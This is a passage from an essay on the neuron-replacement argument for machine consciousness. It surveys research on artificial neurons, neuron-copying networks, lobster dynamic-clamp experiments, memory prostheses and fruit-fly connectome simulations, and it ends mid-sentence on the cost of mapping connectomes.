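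Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors. These respond to glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, but let much current through only if the voltage of the surrounding membrane is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on whether its neighbours on the same branch are active. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer copied the model equally well.

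| Simulated neuron | Network that copied it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Pyramidal cell with NMDA receptors | 7 hidden layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 |

The accuracy score is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

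The seven layers are an upper limit, since a smaller network with the right design might do as well. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the copy was almost as accurate with four layers, and that the seven-layer version had 9.2 million adjustable parameters. Human neurons seem harder to copy than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared simulated cells from layers 2 and 3 of human and rat cortex, and found that networks of every depth tested were less accurate for the human cell, which has larger and more complex dendrites.

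The number of layers a copy needs also depends on what it has to reproduce. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel needed only two in 2003, but they were predicting a cell's average firing rate, not its individual spikes.

### A dendrite that responds to one input but not to two

Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in 2020 that dendrites in the human cortex produce an unusual kind of spike. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes these spikes as largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and smaller as the input gets stronger. This could allow a single dendrite to compute "exclusive or", that is, to respond to input A alone or input B alone but not to both together.

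A neuron that only adds up its inputs can't do this. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and a positive threshold $\theta$, it would need

$$w_A \ge \theta, \qquad w_B \ge \theta, \qquad w_A + w_B < \theta$$

but if each weight is at least $\theta$, their sum is at least $2\theta$. In the dendrite, either input alone produces a large spike, while the two together push it so far past its threshold that the spike is small.

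This rules out a replacement unit that only adds its inputs, but not artificial neurons in general, because a network with one hidden layer can compute exclusive or. The unit's connections are a harder problem, because two signals that meet on one branch have a different effect from the same two signals on separate branches. The unit therefore needs to receive each synapse's signal separately, along with information about where on the cell it arrived. A chip with one input wire would lose this information before any computation began.

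### What these copies leave out

Because real spikes are rare, a copy with an accuracy of 0.99 can still produce almost as many false spikes as real ones. The integrate-and-fire neuron fired 2.1 times a second. Beniaguev and colleagues set its copy to produce a false spike in 0.2 per cent of the milliseconds without a real one. A second contains about 998 such milliseconds, which makes about two false spikes a second. The predicted spikes clustered closely around the real ones, so many of the false spikes were probably real spikes predicted a few milliseconds early or late. Such errors would hardly matter to a neuron that merely adds up its input over 20 milliseconds, but they might matter a good deal to one that responds only when two signals coincide.

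A bigger limitation is that the networks copied a computer model of a cell, so they share the model's omissions and errors. The model left out the effects of neighbouring cells' electric fields and of neuromodulators in the surrounding fluid, and its synapses did not learn. Using a model makes sense because an experimenter can specify every spike arriving at every synapse and record exactly what comes out, which would be extremely hard with the thousands of synapses on a living neuron. But it means the result measures how complicated our best description of a neuron is.

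These copies also use only recent input. The version that *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* trained uses the last 350 milliseconds, which may not show that a burst of signals strengthened a synapse a minute ago. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest adding learning by letting experience change the weights of the first layer, which represent the synapses, while keeping the deeper layers, which represent the cell's fixed machinery, unchanged. This is reasonable, but someone would still have to find the rules by which the first layer changes.

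The results are encouraging about whether a device could keep up with living tissue. The trained network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation it had copied, which had to solve thousands of equations. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes a second kind of network, which also reproduced the way NMDA receptors boost two signals that arrive close together. These results partly answer Cao's worry about speed, because a much shorter description seems to capture most of what the detailed simulation does, at least for a neuron's electrical behaviour.

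### Silicon fitted to living cells

In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) studied slices of rat brain containing pyramidal neurons from the hippocampus and brainstem neurons that help to control breathing. They injected a complicated, varying current into a cell through a fine glass pipette and recorded its voltage. They had also designed an analogue circuit in which transistors imitate ion channels, and had worked out the equations that govern it. A computer searched for the settings at which those equations best fitted slightly less than a second of the recording. The researchers then used the equations to predict how the cell would respond to other currents, 60 sequences in all.

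The researchers write in the abstract that the solid-state neurons respond "nearly identically to biological neurons", and the predicted voltages showed 94 to 97 per cent agreement with the recorded ones. The spike times matched much less closely. The researchers measured this match with a coincidence factor, which is 100 per cent if all the spikes match and zero if no more match than would by chance. In the examples they show, it was 29 and 43 per cent for the hippocampal cell and 56 and 71 per cent for the respiratory cell.

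The two measures differ so much because spikes are brief. The voltage score is 100 per cent minus the typical error, expressed as a share of the full voltage range, which is 145 millivolts. Imagine a neuron that fires ten times a second, with spikes 100 millivolts tall that last a millisecond each, and a copy that tracks its voltage perfectly between spikes but never fires. The spikes take up a hundredth of the time, so the copy's typical error is

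$$\sqrt{0.01 \times 100^2} = 10 \text{ millivolts}$$

or about 7 per cent of the range. A copy that never fired would therefore score 93 per cent, although it would send nothing at all to the rest of the brain. For a replacement unit, the coincidence factor is the number to look at.

Because of noise, even the living cell would not respond identically if it received the same current twice. A coincidence factor of 71 per cent may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks, but noise is a less plausible explanation for a score of 29 per cent.

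The same type of circuit fitted a simulated neuron much more closely, reaching coincidence factors of 91 and 97 per cent. The living cells were noisier and contained mechanisms that the equations left out, so a good copy of a simulated neuron is only weak evidence that the same method would copy a real one.

Abu-Hassan and colleagues also gave their circuit an easier task than a replacement neuron would face. They blocked the synapses with drugs and injected all the current at the cell body, which let them treat the dendrites as passive cables. In a living brain, most signals arrive on the dendrites, where they can set off local spikes. The researchers say the circuit would need a second compartment to represent this.

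The hardware does weaken Chirimuuta's argument from the energy that computing clusters use. The respiratory circuit used 579 picojoules per spike. If 86 billion such circuits each fired once a second, and their power fell in proportion to their firing rate, they would need

$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 5.79 \times 10^{-10} \approx 50 \text{ watts}$$

The 50-watt figure leaves out dendrites, synapses and wiring, which would add a lot, and the circuit may use power even when it isn't firing. But nobody had optimised the circuit to save power, and 50 watts is only about three times what a brain uses.

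### Matching the brain's voltages and rhythms

Other engineers have tried to make artificial neurons that share general properties of living ones, without copying any particular cell. Many earlier devices needed too high a voltage to connect directly to tissue. In *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors* (2020), Fu, Liu and colleagues used protein wires harvested from a bacterium to build memristors, which are components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. These memristors switch at 40 to 100 millivolts. In 2025 UMass Amherst announced an artificial neuron, made with the same kind of wire, that works at 0.1 volts, about the size of a real spike. According to the university, earlier versions used ten times the voltage and a hundred times the power. This solves the voltage problem, but a device can still produce spikes of the right size at the wrong times.

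Midya, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex*, matched the pattern of firing. They recorded neurons in three areas of the cortex of awake monkeys, which deal with seeing motion, planning a reach and preparing a movement. By adjusting the voltage, temperature or circuit around a single memristor, they could make it fire with the irregularity typical of each area. One of their measures was the coefficient of variation,

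$$CV_1 = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the intervals between spikes}}{\text{mean interval}}$$

which is zero for a perfectly regular neuron and larger for an irregular one. A replacement unit does need some randomness, but what it has to match is the probability of a spike *given the input*. Two neurons can have the same coefficient of variation and respond to completely different things, so matching it shows that the device can be as irregular as a cortical neuron and leaves open whether it could do that neuron's work.

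In April 2026 a team led by Mark Hersam sent signals from artificial neurons to living cells. Northwestern University's *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells* explains that the team printed the devices from inks containing flakes of graphene and molybdenum disulfide. The devices can produce single spikes, steady firing or bursts. When the researchers applied these signals to slices of mouse cerebellum, the living neurons responded. Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells* reports that the living neurons fired at the same pace as the devices.

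The experiment, which headlines describe as talking to brain cells, showed signals passing in one direction, from the artificial neuron to the tissue. An ordinary stimulating electrode can also drive tissue, though the artificial neuron's spikes are more natural. To replace a neuron, the artificial one would also have to receive the tissue's signals and fire only when the original would have fired.

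### Electronic neurons in a lobster

Devices that exchange signals with living neurons in both directions are much older. Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues, in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, connected simulated neurons to living ones in real time. The technique, now called the dynamic clamp, uses an electrode to measure the living cell's voltage $V$. A computer calculates the current that a synapse from the simulated neuron would produce,

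$$I = g\,(V_{\text{rev}} - V)$$

where $g$ is how far the synapse is open and $V_{\text{rev}}$ is the voltage towards which it pulls the cell. The electrode injects that current, and the computer repeats the calculation many times a second. The living cell responds much as it would to a real synapse.

The best-known experiments used the California spiny lobster. A group of 14 neurons produces the rhythm that moves food from its stomach to the rest of its digestive system. In October 1999 UCSD announced that Henry Abarbanel, Mikhail Rabinovich, Allen Selverston and their colleagues had connected an electronic neuron, made from $7.50 worth of parts, to this circuit. Removing some crucial neurons disturbed the rhythm, and adding the electronic one restored it. The group published the work in 2000.

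The electronic neuron could be so cheap because it ignored nearly all the biology. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give the equations for a later version:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{x} &= ay + bx^2 - cx^3 - dz + I\\
\dot{y} &= e - fx^2 - y - gw\\
\dot{z} &= \mu\,\big(-z + S(x+h)\big)\\
\dot{w} &= \nu\,\big(-kw + r(y+l)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x$ is the voltage, $y$ a fast current, $z$ a slow one, and $w$ an even slower process that represents the movement of calcium inside the cell. $I$ is the input, and the other letters are constants. The first version used only $x$, $y$ and $z$, whereas a detailed description of the cell would have needed hundreds of variables. The group built the device from analogue components because digital ones would have been slow and needed converters to connect them to living cells.

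Of these studies, this one comes closest to the first step of the surgeons' operation. A device took over the role of a missing neuron, and the rest of the circuit worked normally again. The result is also good evidence that a copy doesn't always need a neuron's molecular detail, though Cao's argument might lead one to expect that it does. Its implications for brains depend on why such a rough copy was good enough.

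Part of the answer may be that the circuit corrects small errors that would grow in an isolated neuron. Abarbanel (2000), in *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons*, describes the individual neurons as chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their state grow quickly, although together they produce a regular rhythm. The electronic neurons do the same. When Pinto and colleagues connected two of them, each chaotic by itself, they burst together regularly over a range of coupling strengths, even though their components were accurate only to about 5 per cent.

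A circuit that pumps food has to produce one steady rhythm, and evolution would favour a circuit that recovers its rhythm after a disturbance. A cortical neuron may have to respond differently to thousands of patterns of input, and the cortex has no single rhythm to recover. The brain areas that matter for consciousness may therefore not tolerate rough copies of neurons as the lobster's circuit does.

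The test of success was also lenient, because the researchers checked whether the rhythm had come back, and many different units might have restored it. In recent work, researchers design for the target rhythm from the start. Reyes-Sanchez, Amaducci and colleagues (2023), in *Automatized offline and online exploration to achieve a target dynamics*, describe software that searches for settings that make a circuit of living and model neurons behave as the experimenter wants. This is a sensible way to build a medical device, but the replacement argument requires a unit that matches the neuron it replaces in every situation, and a unit tuned for one situation may fail in another.

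Living neurons may also hide a copy's faults by adapting to it. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder used the dynamic clamp to add a simulated neuron to the lobster's circuit. This slowed the rhythm, but over the following hours the living part of the circuit sped up. If the surgeons' patient behaved normally a week after the operation, it might be because the remaining neurons had compensated for poor copies. Compensating would become harder as fewer living neurons remained, so early successes might not predict the results of later replacements.

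UCSD said the group's next step was to replace the lobster's neurons one by one with electronic ones. A complete series of replacements would be a small version of the path from Dave to Robot. It would test whether the first two premises hold for this circuit, but it would not test premise 4.

In all these experiments, wires and electrodes took the place of synapses. The American Physical Society notes that the electronic neuron reproduced the activity of the cell body and that separate circuits represented its connections. Its neighbours received the current that a transmitter would have caused, but not the transmitter itself. Artificial connections can still work well between living cells. Szücs, Huerta and colleagues used them to join the living circuits of two lobsters (*Robust microcircuit synchronization by inhibitory connections*, 2009).

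### Memory prostheses in patients

Hippocampal prostheses may look like the same operation in a human brain. Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and their colleagues developed the best-known one and tested it in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. In the hippocampus, area CA3 sends signals to area CA1. The researchers recorded spikes in both areas while the patients did a memory task, and fitted a model that predicts CA1's firing from CA3's. They then stimulated CA1 with the pattern the model associated with successful remembering, and the patients remembered pictures better.

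The prosthesis stimulated neurons but did not replace any. The surgeons removed no tissue, and the patients' own pathway from CA3 to CA1 kept working alongside the device. In earlier experiments on rats, the group impaired the hippocampus with a drug and used stimulation to restore performance on a memory task. The device compensated for the impaired pathway, but the neurons it stimulated were still alive and carried out the rest of the processing. Each electrode also affects many cells around its tip, whereas a replacement unit would have to reach the particular cells that its neuron reached.

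The prosthesis provides more limited evidence for premise 2. It suggests that a model can capture enough of the relation between two groups of neurons to be useful to the brain that contains them. However, memory scores could improve even if the model got many spikes wrong. The patients stayed conscious, but they still had all their neurons, so this is not evidence about whether silicon replacements would preserve consciousness.

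### What a replacement unit would still have to do

A unit replacing a cortical neuron would first need to receive the neuron's inputs. The silicon neurons received one current at the cell body, and the electronic neuron in the lobster experiment had a few connections. A pyramidal cell has thousands of synapses, and surgeons would have to connect the unit at each one without damaging the cells on the other side.

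An artificial neuron would also have to learn as the original would have. Engineers can build artificial synapses that grow stronger with use, but matching a particular neuron means changing each synapse by the right amount, in response to the right combinations of signals and neuromodulators. The artificial neuron would also need the slower adjustment that Prinz and Marder observed, in which cells respond over hours to a change in the activity around them. None of the copies described here adjusts itself in that way.

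Growth is even harder. A graph can easily include synapses that have not formed yet, but in tissue the unit would need a physical way to reach the places where they might form, or to accept a connection from a living axon that grew towards it.

The unit would also have to handle chemicals. Some experimental devices can detect a transmitter and release it, but a neuron may release several substances and respond to dozens. A device that stores a chemical also eventually runs out unless something makes more. Finally, the unit would have to produce the neuron's electric field.

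An artificial replacement neuron would also have to keep working for decades. Timothée Levi, a bioelectronics researcher who was not involved in the Northwestern work, told Live Science that artificial neurons can so far control living ones only for a short time. In the same article, Hersam said that engineers have separate devices that mimic different parts of the brain, and that the open problem is combining them into circuits that can do everything the brain does.

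## Simulations built from wiring diagrams

Some researchers simulate a whole nervous system rather than copying one neuron as accurately as possible. They take a map of the system, put the same very simple unit at every node, and see how much of the animal's behaviour the network reproduces. If this works, a replacement neuron may be able to leave out much of the original's detail. Most of the work uses the fruit fly, because researchers have complete wiring diagrams of its brain and know what many of its neurons do.

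### From a map to a running network

To make a connectome, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, slice it very thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. According to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the corrections took 33 person-years for the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain. Researchers can write a connectome as a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Most entries are zero, because most pairs of neurons are not connected. A plus or minus sign shows whether neuron $j$ excites or inhibits the cells it contacts, which researchers infer from the transmitter it seems to use.

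To run the network, they also need a rule for each unit. The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In the version that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied to the fly, each neuron has a voltage $v_i$ and a synaptic input $g_i$, which follow

$$T_m\,\frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau\,\frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

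When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by $W A_{ij}$ after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. This input then decays with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage of neuron $i$ responds more slowly, with a time constant $T_m$ of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage rises from its resting level of −52 millivolts to −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires, returns to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

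The constant $W$, 0.275 millivolts, sets the strength of every synapse in the simulated brain. Solving the equations shows that a jump of size $w$ raises the voltage by at most about $0.16w$, so one synapse adds about 0.043 millivolts. About 160 excitatory synapses must therefore act together to make a resting neuron fire. Their positions on the cell don't matter, because the model treats each neuron as a single point and leaves out what its dendrites do.

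The matrix supplies only a small part of what this calculation needs. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how much current each one passes or how long the signal takes. It also omits each neuron's threshold and how quickly its voltage leaks away. It records a dead brain at a single moment, so it doesn't include the rules by which synapses change with experience. Shiu and colleagues dealt with these gaps by giving every neuron the same electrical properties and leaving out learning. They also left out neuromodulators and gap junctions, which they could not identify in the microscope images.

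### Feeding and grooming in a simulated fly brain

Shiu and colleagues' network had 127,400 neurons, and $W$ was its only adjustable number. They took the other constants from earlier work on flies and did not train the network to do anything. They set $W$ so that stimulating the network's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

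They had tuned $W$ to make sugar activate MN9, so that response was not a real test of the model. But it did depend on the wiring. When they randomly shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them when the weights were correct.

A better test was to predict what other neurons do. Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, 4 did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but guessing that no type would lift the proboscis would have been right about 92. The model's more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that did lift it, with only one false alarm.

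The model also contradicted earlier work suggesting that neurons with a receptor called Ir94e, which respond to low concentrations of salt, attract flies to it. In the simulation, these neurons inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar but still extended it to strong sugar, as the model had also predicted. In a separate circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would barely activate a particular cell, even though the 78 synapses they make on it would suggest a stronger effect.

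Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91 per cent were correct. Without the 106 cell types, most of which had no effect on the proboscis, the figure was 84 per cent. Making $W$ 30 per cent larger or smaller reduced the overall accuracy only to 88 or 85 per cent, so the results didn't depend on a precise choice of $W$.

This is good evidence that some of a fly's behaviour depends mainly on which neurons connect to which. But most of the predictions were about coarse outcomes, such as whether a neuron would fire at all or whether silencing it would weaken a response. Shiu and colleagues say the model's firing rates are unlikely to be right. The model could pass nearly all of these tests without matching any neuron's spikes closely enough to replace that neuron.

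The simulation's errors also show what a wiring diagram leaves out. In living flies, activating a type of neuron called Phantom lifts the proboscis, possibly because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which would free the cells that drive MN9 to fire. The simulation could not reproduce this, because its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also underestimated the importance of a type called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea acts partly through neuropeptides, which the model omits.

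### Whether wiring fixes a network's activity

Two networks with the same wiring diagram can behave quite differently. Suppose that a group of neurons excites itself through 10 synapses, each of strength $w$, and that its activity $r$ would otherwise die away:

$$\tau\,\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + 10\,w\,r$$

If $w$ is 0.09, any activity fades, but if $w$ is 0.11, the activity grows until something else limits it. The matrix has a 10 in both cases, so it doesn't show which will happen.

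Something similar happened in a larger simulation of the fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used Shiu and colleagues' settings for 172,433 cells from the brain and nerve cord of one female. They gave the network artificial odours and looked at its Kenyon cells, which a fly uses to remember smells. In a living fly, 5 to 10 per cent of these cells respond to an odour. In the simulation about 68 per cent fired, mostly the same ones for different odours, and they kept firing after the input stopped. The cause was a loop of neurons exciting each other in the region that first processes smells. When the researchers kept every connection but reduced the strength of one class of synapse in this loop to 15 per cent of its original value, the typical share of active Kenyon cells fell to about 7 per cent.

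Researchers can try to find the missing numbers by training a network to do what the real circuit does. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the cells that detect motion. Their network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same electrical properties, and that all synapses between the same two types are equally strong, which left 734 unknown numbers. They showed the network videos and adjusted these numbers until the network could be used to work out how things in the scene were moving. They trained it without any recordings from flies' neurons.

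They then compared the network's neurons with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. They trained 50 versions of the network, and the typical response across them was correct for all 32 cell types whose response was known. The networks also reproduced the fly's best-known motion detectors, each of which responds most strongly to movement in a particular direction.

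The networks needed both the detailed wiring and the training to predict the neurons' activity well. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, they still predicted most preferences for light or dark, but predicted neurons' preferred directions poorly. Trained networks that specified only which types of neuron connect to which also predicted activity poorly. For this circuit, then, the connectome determines some of the neurons' properties but not others.

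Training for a task doesn't always lead to the same solution, either. The 50 networks reached a variety of settings. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, such as remembering a signal or keeping track of a position. Networks that did a task about equally well could differ strikingly in how they did it. These networks had no connectome to constrain them, so the result shows only how far a task by itself determines the solution. Minnick and colleagues note that wiring alone often doesn't determine a network's activity either, if the properties of its neurons are unknown. Randi and colleagues found that measured signals in the worm differ from what its anatomy predicts.

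So the surgeons could not work out how to build the replacement units from a perfect map of a patient's synapses alone. They could adjust the units until the patient behaved normally, but the resulting network might work differently from the original brain.

### Simulated flies with bodies

Giving a simulated brain one stimulus and watching one motor neuron is a narrow test, because it leaves out how an animal's movements change what it senses next. Researchers have therefore begun connecting connectome models to simulated bodies. The best-known attempt came from Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that in March 2026 the company announced it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, then walks on and starts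 to eat.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more modest account. The team, which included Philip Shiu, combined existing parts. The brain was Shiu and colleagues' model, with visual input from Lappalainen and colleagues' network. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints that moves in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed sensory signals to the brain and commands to the body.

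Controllers that came with the body model worked out how to move the legs. Their developers had already trained them to imitate the walking of real flies. The brain model supplied only simple instructions, through a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain towards its body. Two types of descending neuron controlled turning, another set the forward speed, and others started grooming, while MN9 started feeding. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these affected the body. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

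The realistic walking is therefore evidence that the controllers were good, but almost no evidence about the connectome. The brain model did turn taste and touch into signals for feeding and grooming, but Shiu and colleagues had already shown this without a body. Eon Systems calls the visual input "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little effect on what the fly did. Learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing. The company also says the work does not prove that a brain's structure is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

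Later in the year many more people began experimenting with fly brains. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) had introduced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and Google announced the map's publication on 3 September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The map has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science. The nerve cord, roughly equivalent to our spinal cord, contains the motor neurons for the legs, so modellers could now follow signals from the senses to the muscles.

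Within days, programmers were using the map to play video games. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes how Alex Wormuth fed each frame of *Doom* into the simulated sensory neurons and turned the resulting activity into movements in the game. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine cells as a kind of teaching signal. In another demonstration, the network controlled Mario, who jumped around and repeatedly bumped into walls (Gizmodo, 2026). Others connected it to *Minecraft* and to the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

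Mineault, a neuroscientist, examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that most of those whose code he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* demonstration said it was overtrained on one song and didn't work on others, so it made little use of what the fly "saw". Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own weights. In those cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point". He welcomes the public's interest but insists that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious.

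The replacement argument gives no reason to disagree with him. Its conclusion applies only to functional isomorphs, and none of these networks is close to being a functional isomorph of a real fly's brain. Someone could accept all four premises and still think the networks feel nothing.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon Systems' announcement, a group at the University of Washington released an experiment that showed how little a realistic video can prove. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to control a simulated fly. The worm has no legs and moves by wriggling. A fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than the worm has neurons in total.

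The researchers built the worm's network much as others had built the fly's. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses, and its sign on the transmitter. Like most of the worm's neurons, the units had graded activity instead of spikes. They never trained the network.

They then connected it to a fly body with 42 actuators, which turn the joints of its six legs. The body had 148 sensors that reported the angles of its joints and how these were changing. The researchers mixed the sensor readings at random and sent the mixtures to the worm's sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally responded to, such as touch or chemicals. They also trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours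 those that earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed recordings of real flies walking.

The simulated fly walked very realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination that matched those of real flies. The worm's neurons were active in a regular cycle, but only because the body's sensors sent them a new cycle of signals with every step. The worm network turned these signals into complicated patterns of activity, and the trained network learned which forces to apply for each pattern. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome without loss, because all the learning took place in the trained network that controlled the legs.

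They call the result "biologically meaningless" and say that it teaches us nothing about worms or flies. But it does show that a simulated animal can move like a real one even when its "brain" belongs to a different species. Realistic movement is most misleading when researchers train part of the model to reproduce the behaviour they later offer as evidence. Brunton and colleagues think that training the connectome itself would make this problem worse. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) similarly builds a fly's connectome into the structure of a controller that learns to move a fly's body. In this case the brain and body belong to the same species, but realistic movement is still weak evidence that the controller works as a fly's brain does.

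This matters for premise 3, which says that a brain of good copies would behave as before. Normal behaviour would not show that the copies were good, so we would have to examine the brain's internal workings to know whether Chalmers's argument applied. If the surgeons trained a large network to control the patient's muscles and speech, the patient might talk and move normally no matter what had replaced the cortex. Such a patient would not be a functional isomorph, so the argument would give us no reason to think that they were conscious.

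### Testing whether the wiring matters

Modellers can guard against this mistake by scrambling the wiring and rerunning the test. If the scrambled network does just as well, the test provides no evidence about the connectome. Shiu and colleagues used a simple control of this kind when they shuffled the weights, and two studies from the autumn of 2026 used more elaborate ones.

In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the neurons that control walking in two male flies. They trained none of the connections and read the output directly from the leg motor neurons. In each simulation, they stimulated two descending neurons that make a fly walk forward. They compared networks with the real wiring to rewired versions that kept some general features, such as how many connections each neuron had.

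Rewired networks could also produce a rhythm, and in one fly, 19 of 40 produced a stronger one than the real network did. But walking also requires opposing muscles to take turns bending and straightening each leg. Guan and colleagues scored how strongly the neurons for opposing muscles alternated, with 1 meaning that every pair alternated perfectly. In the first fly, the real network scored 0.31, and none of the rewired ones scored above 0.15. In the second fly, the real network scored 0.17 and the best rewired one scored 0.08.

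The explanation seems to be an arrangement that the physiologist Charles Sherrington proposed more than a century ago, in which the pathways that excite one muscle also inhibit its opponent. Only the two real networks had this arrangement. When the researchers swapped connections between opposing muscles, the muscles began to act together instead of alternating, though much of the rhythm remained. Checking only for a walking rhythm would therefore have suggested that the wiring hardly mattered. But even the real wiring coordinated the simulated muscles only weakly, with a score of 0.31, far below 1.

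Minnick and colleagues put their untrained network in the NeuroMechFly body and had it search for 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls in the way. It reached 95 per cent of them. A rewired network with the same number of connections for each neuron reached 18 per cent, and a fly that wandered at random reached about 7 per cent. When the researchers replayed the successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached only 2 per cent. The network's success therefore depended on both its wiring and its sensory input.

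This is much better evidence than a realistic walk, because the wrong wiring failed. But the researchers wrote the rules that turned neural activity into steps and turns, and these rules didn't always match the animal. A living fly turns towards the side on which a certain descending neuron becomes active. In the simulation, this activity had the expected effect on the leg neurons, but the body turned the other way.

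They also tested 15 pathways without the body, using standards they had written down beforehand, and seven passed. One that did not was the last link in the fly's escape response, where a large neuron called the giant fibre makes the jump muscle contract. In the animal, gap junctions carry much of this signal, but the graph had no edge for them. When the researchers added one as a stand-in, the muscle's neuron followed the giant fibre.

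### How far this is from emulating a brain

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field whose authors include Shiu, defines a *simulation* as a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and an *emulation* as one that matches them by reproducing the causes inside the system at some chosen level of detail. The distinction comes from a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event unless the writer had forgotten it.

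Zanichelli and colleagues describe a scale from pure simulation to what they call a minimal brain emulation. Shiu and colleagues' simulated fly brain does well on some parts of the scale and badly on others.

| Feature | Minimal brain emulation | Shiu and colleagues' fly brain |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Complete, with verified synapses | Connectome of the central brain, with predicted transmitters |
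| Coverage | Roughly the whole body | 127,400 brain neurons |
| Cell types | Diverse, perhaps including cells other than neurons | Excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | Full, including growth and loss of connections | None |
| Each neuron | Several compartments | A single point |
| Neuromodulation | Interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Timing | Microseconds or faster | The timescale of spikes |

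Meeting these standards would only make a model a candidate. Researchers would still have to compare it with the living brain to find out whether it was accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation needs, so the list is a considered guess. The replacement argument sets a stricter standard for behaviour, which has to be right in all circumstances, but a looser one for what is inside each unit.

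No one has mapped the complete wiring diagram of a larger animal's brain. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as the fly's whole brain. In humans, the largest piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. People had fully checked 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

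Costs have fallen quickly, from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost

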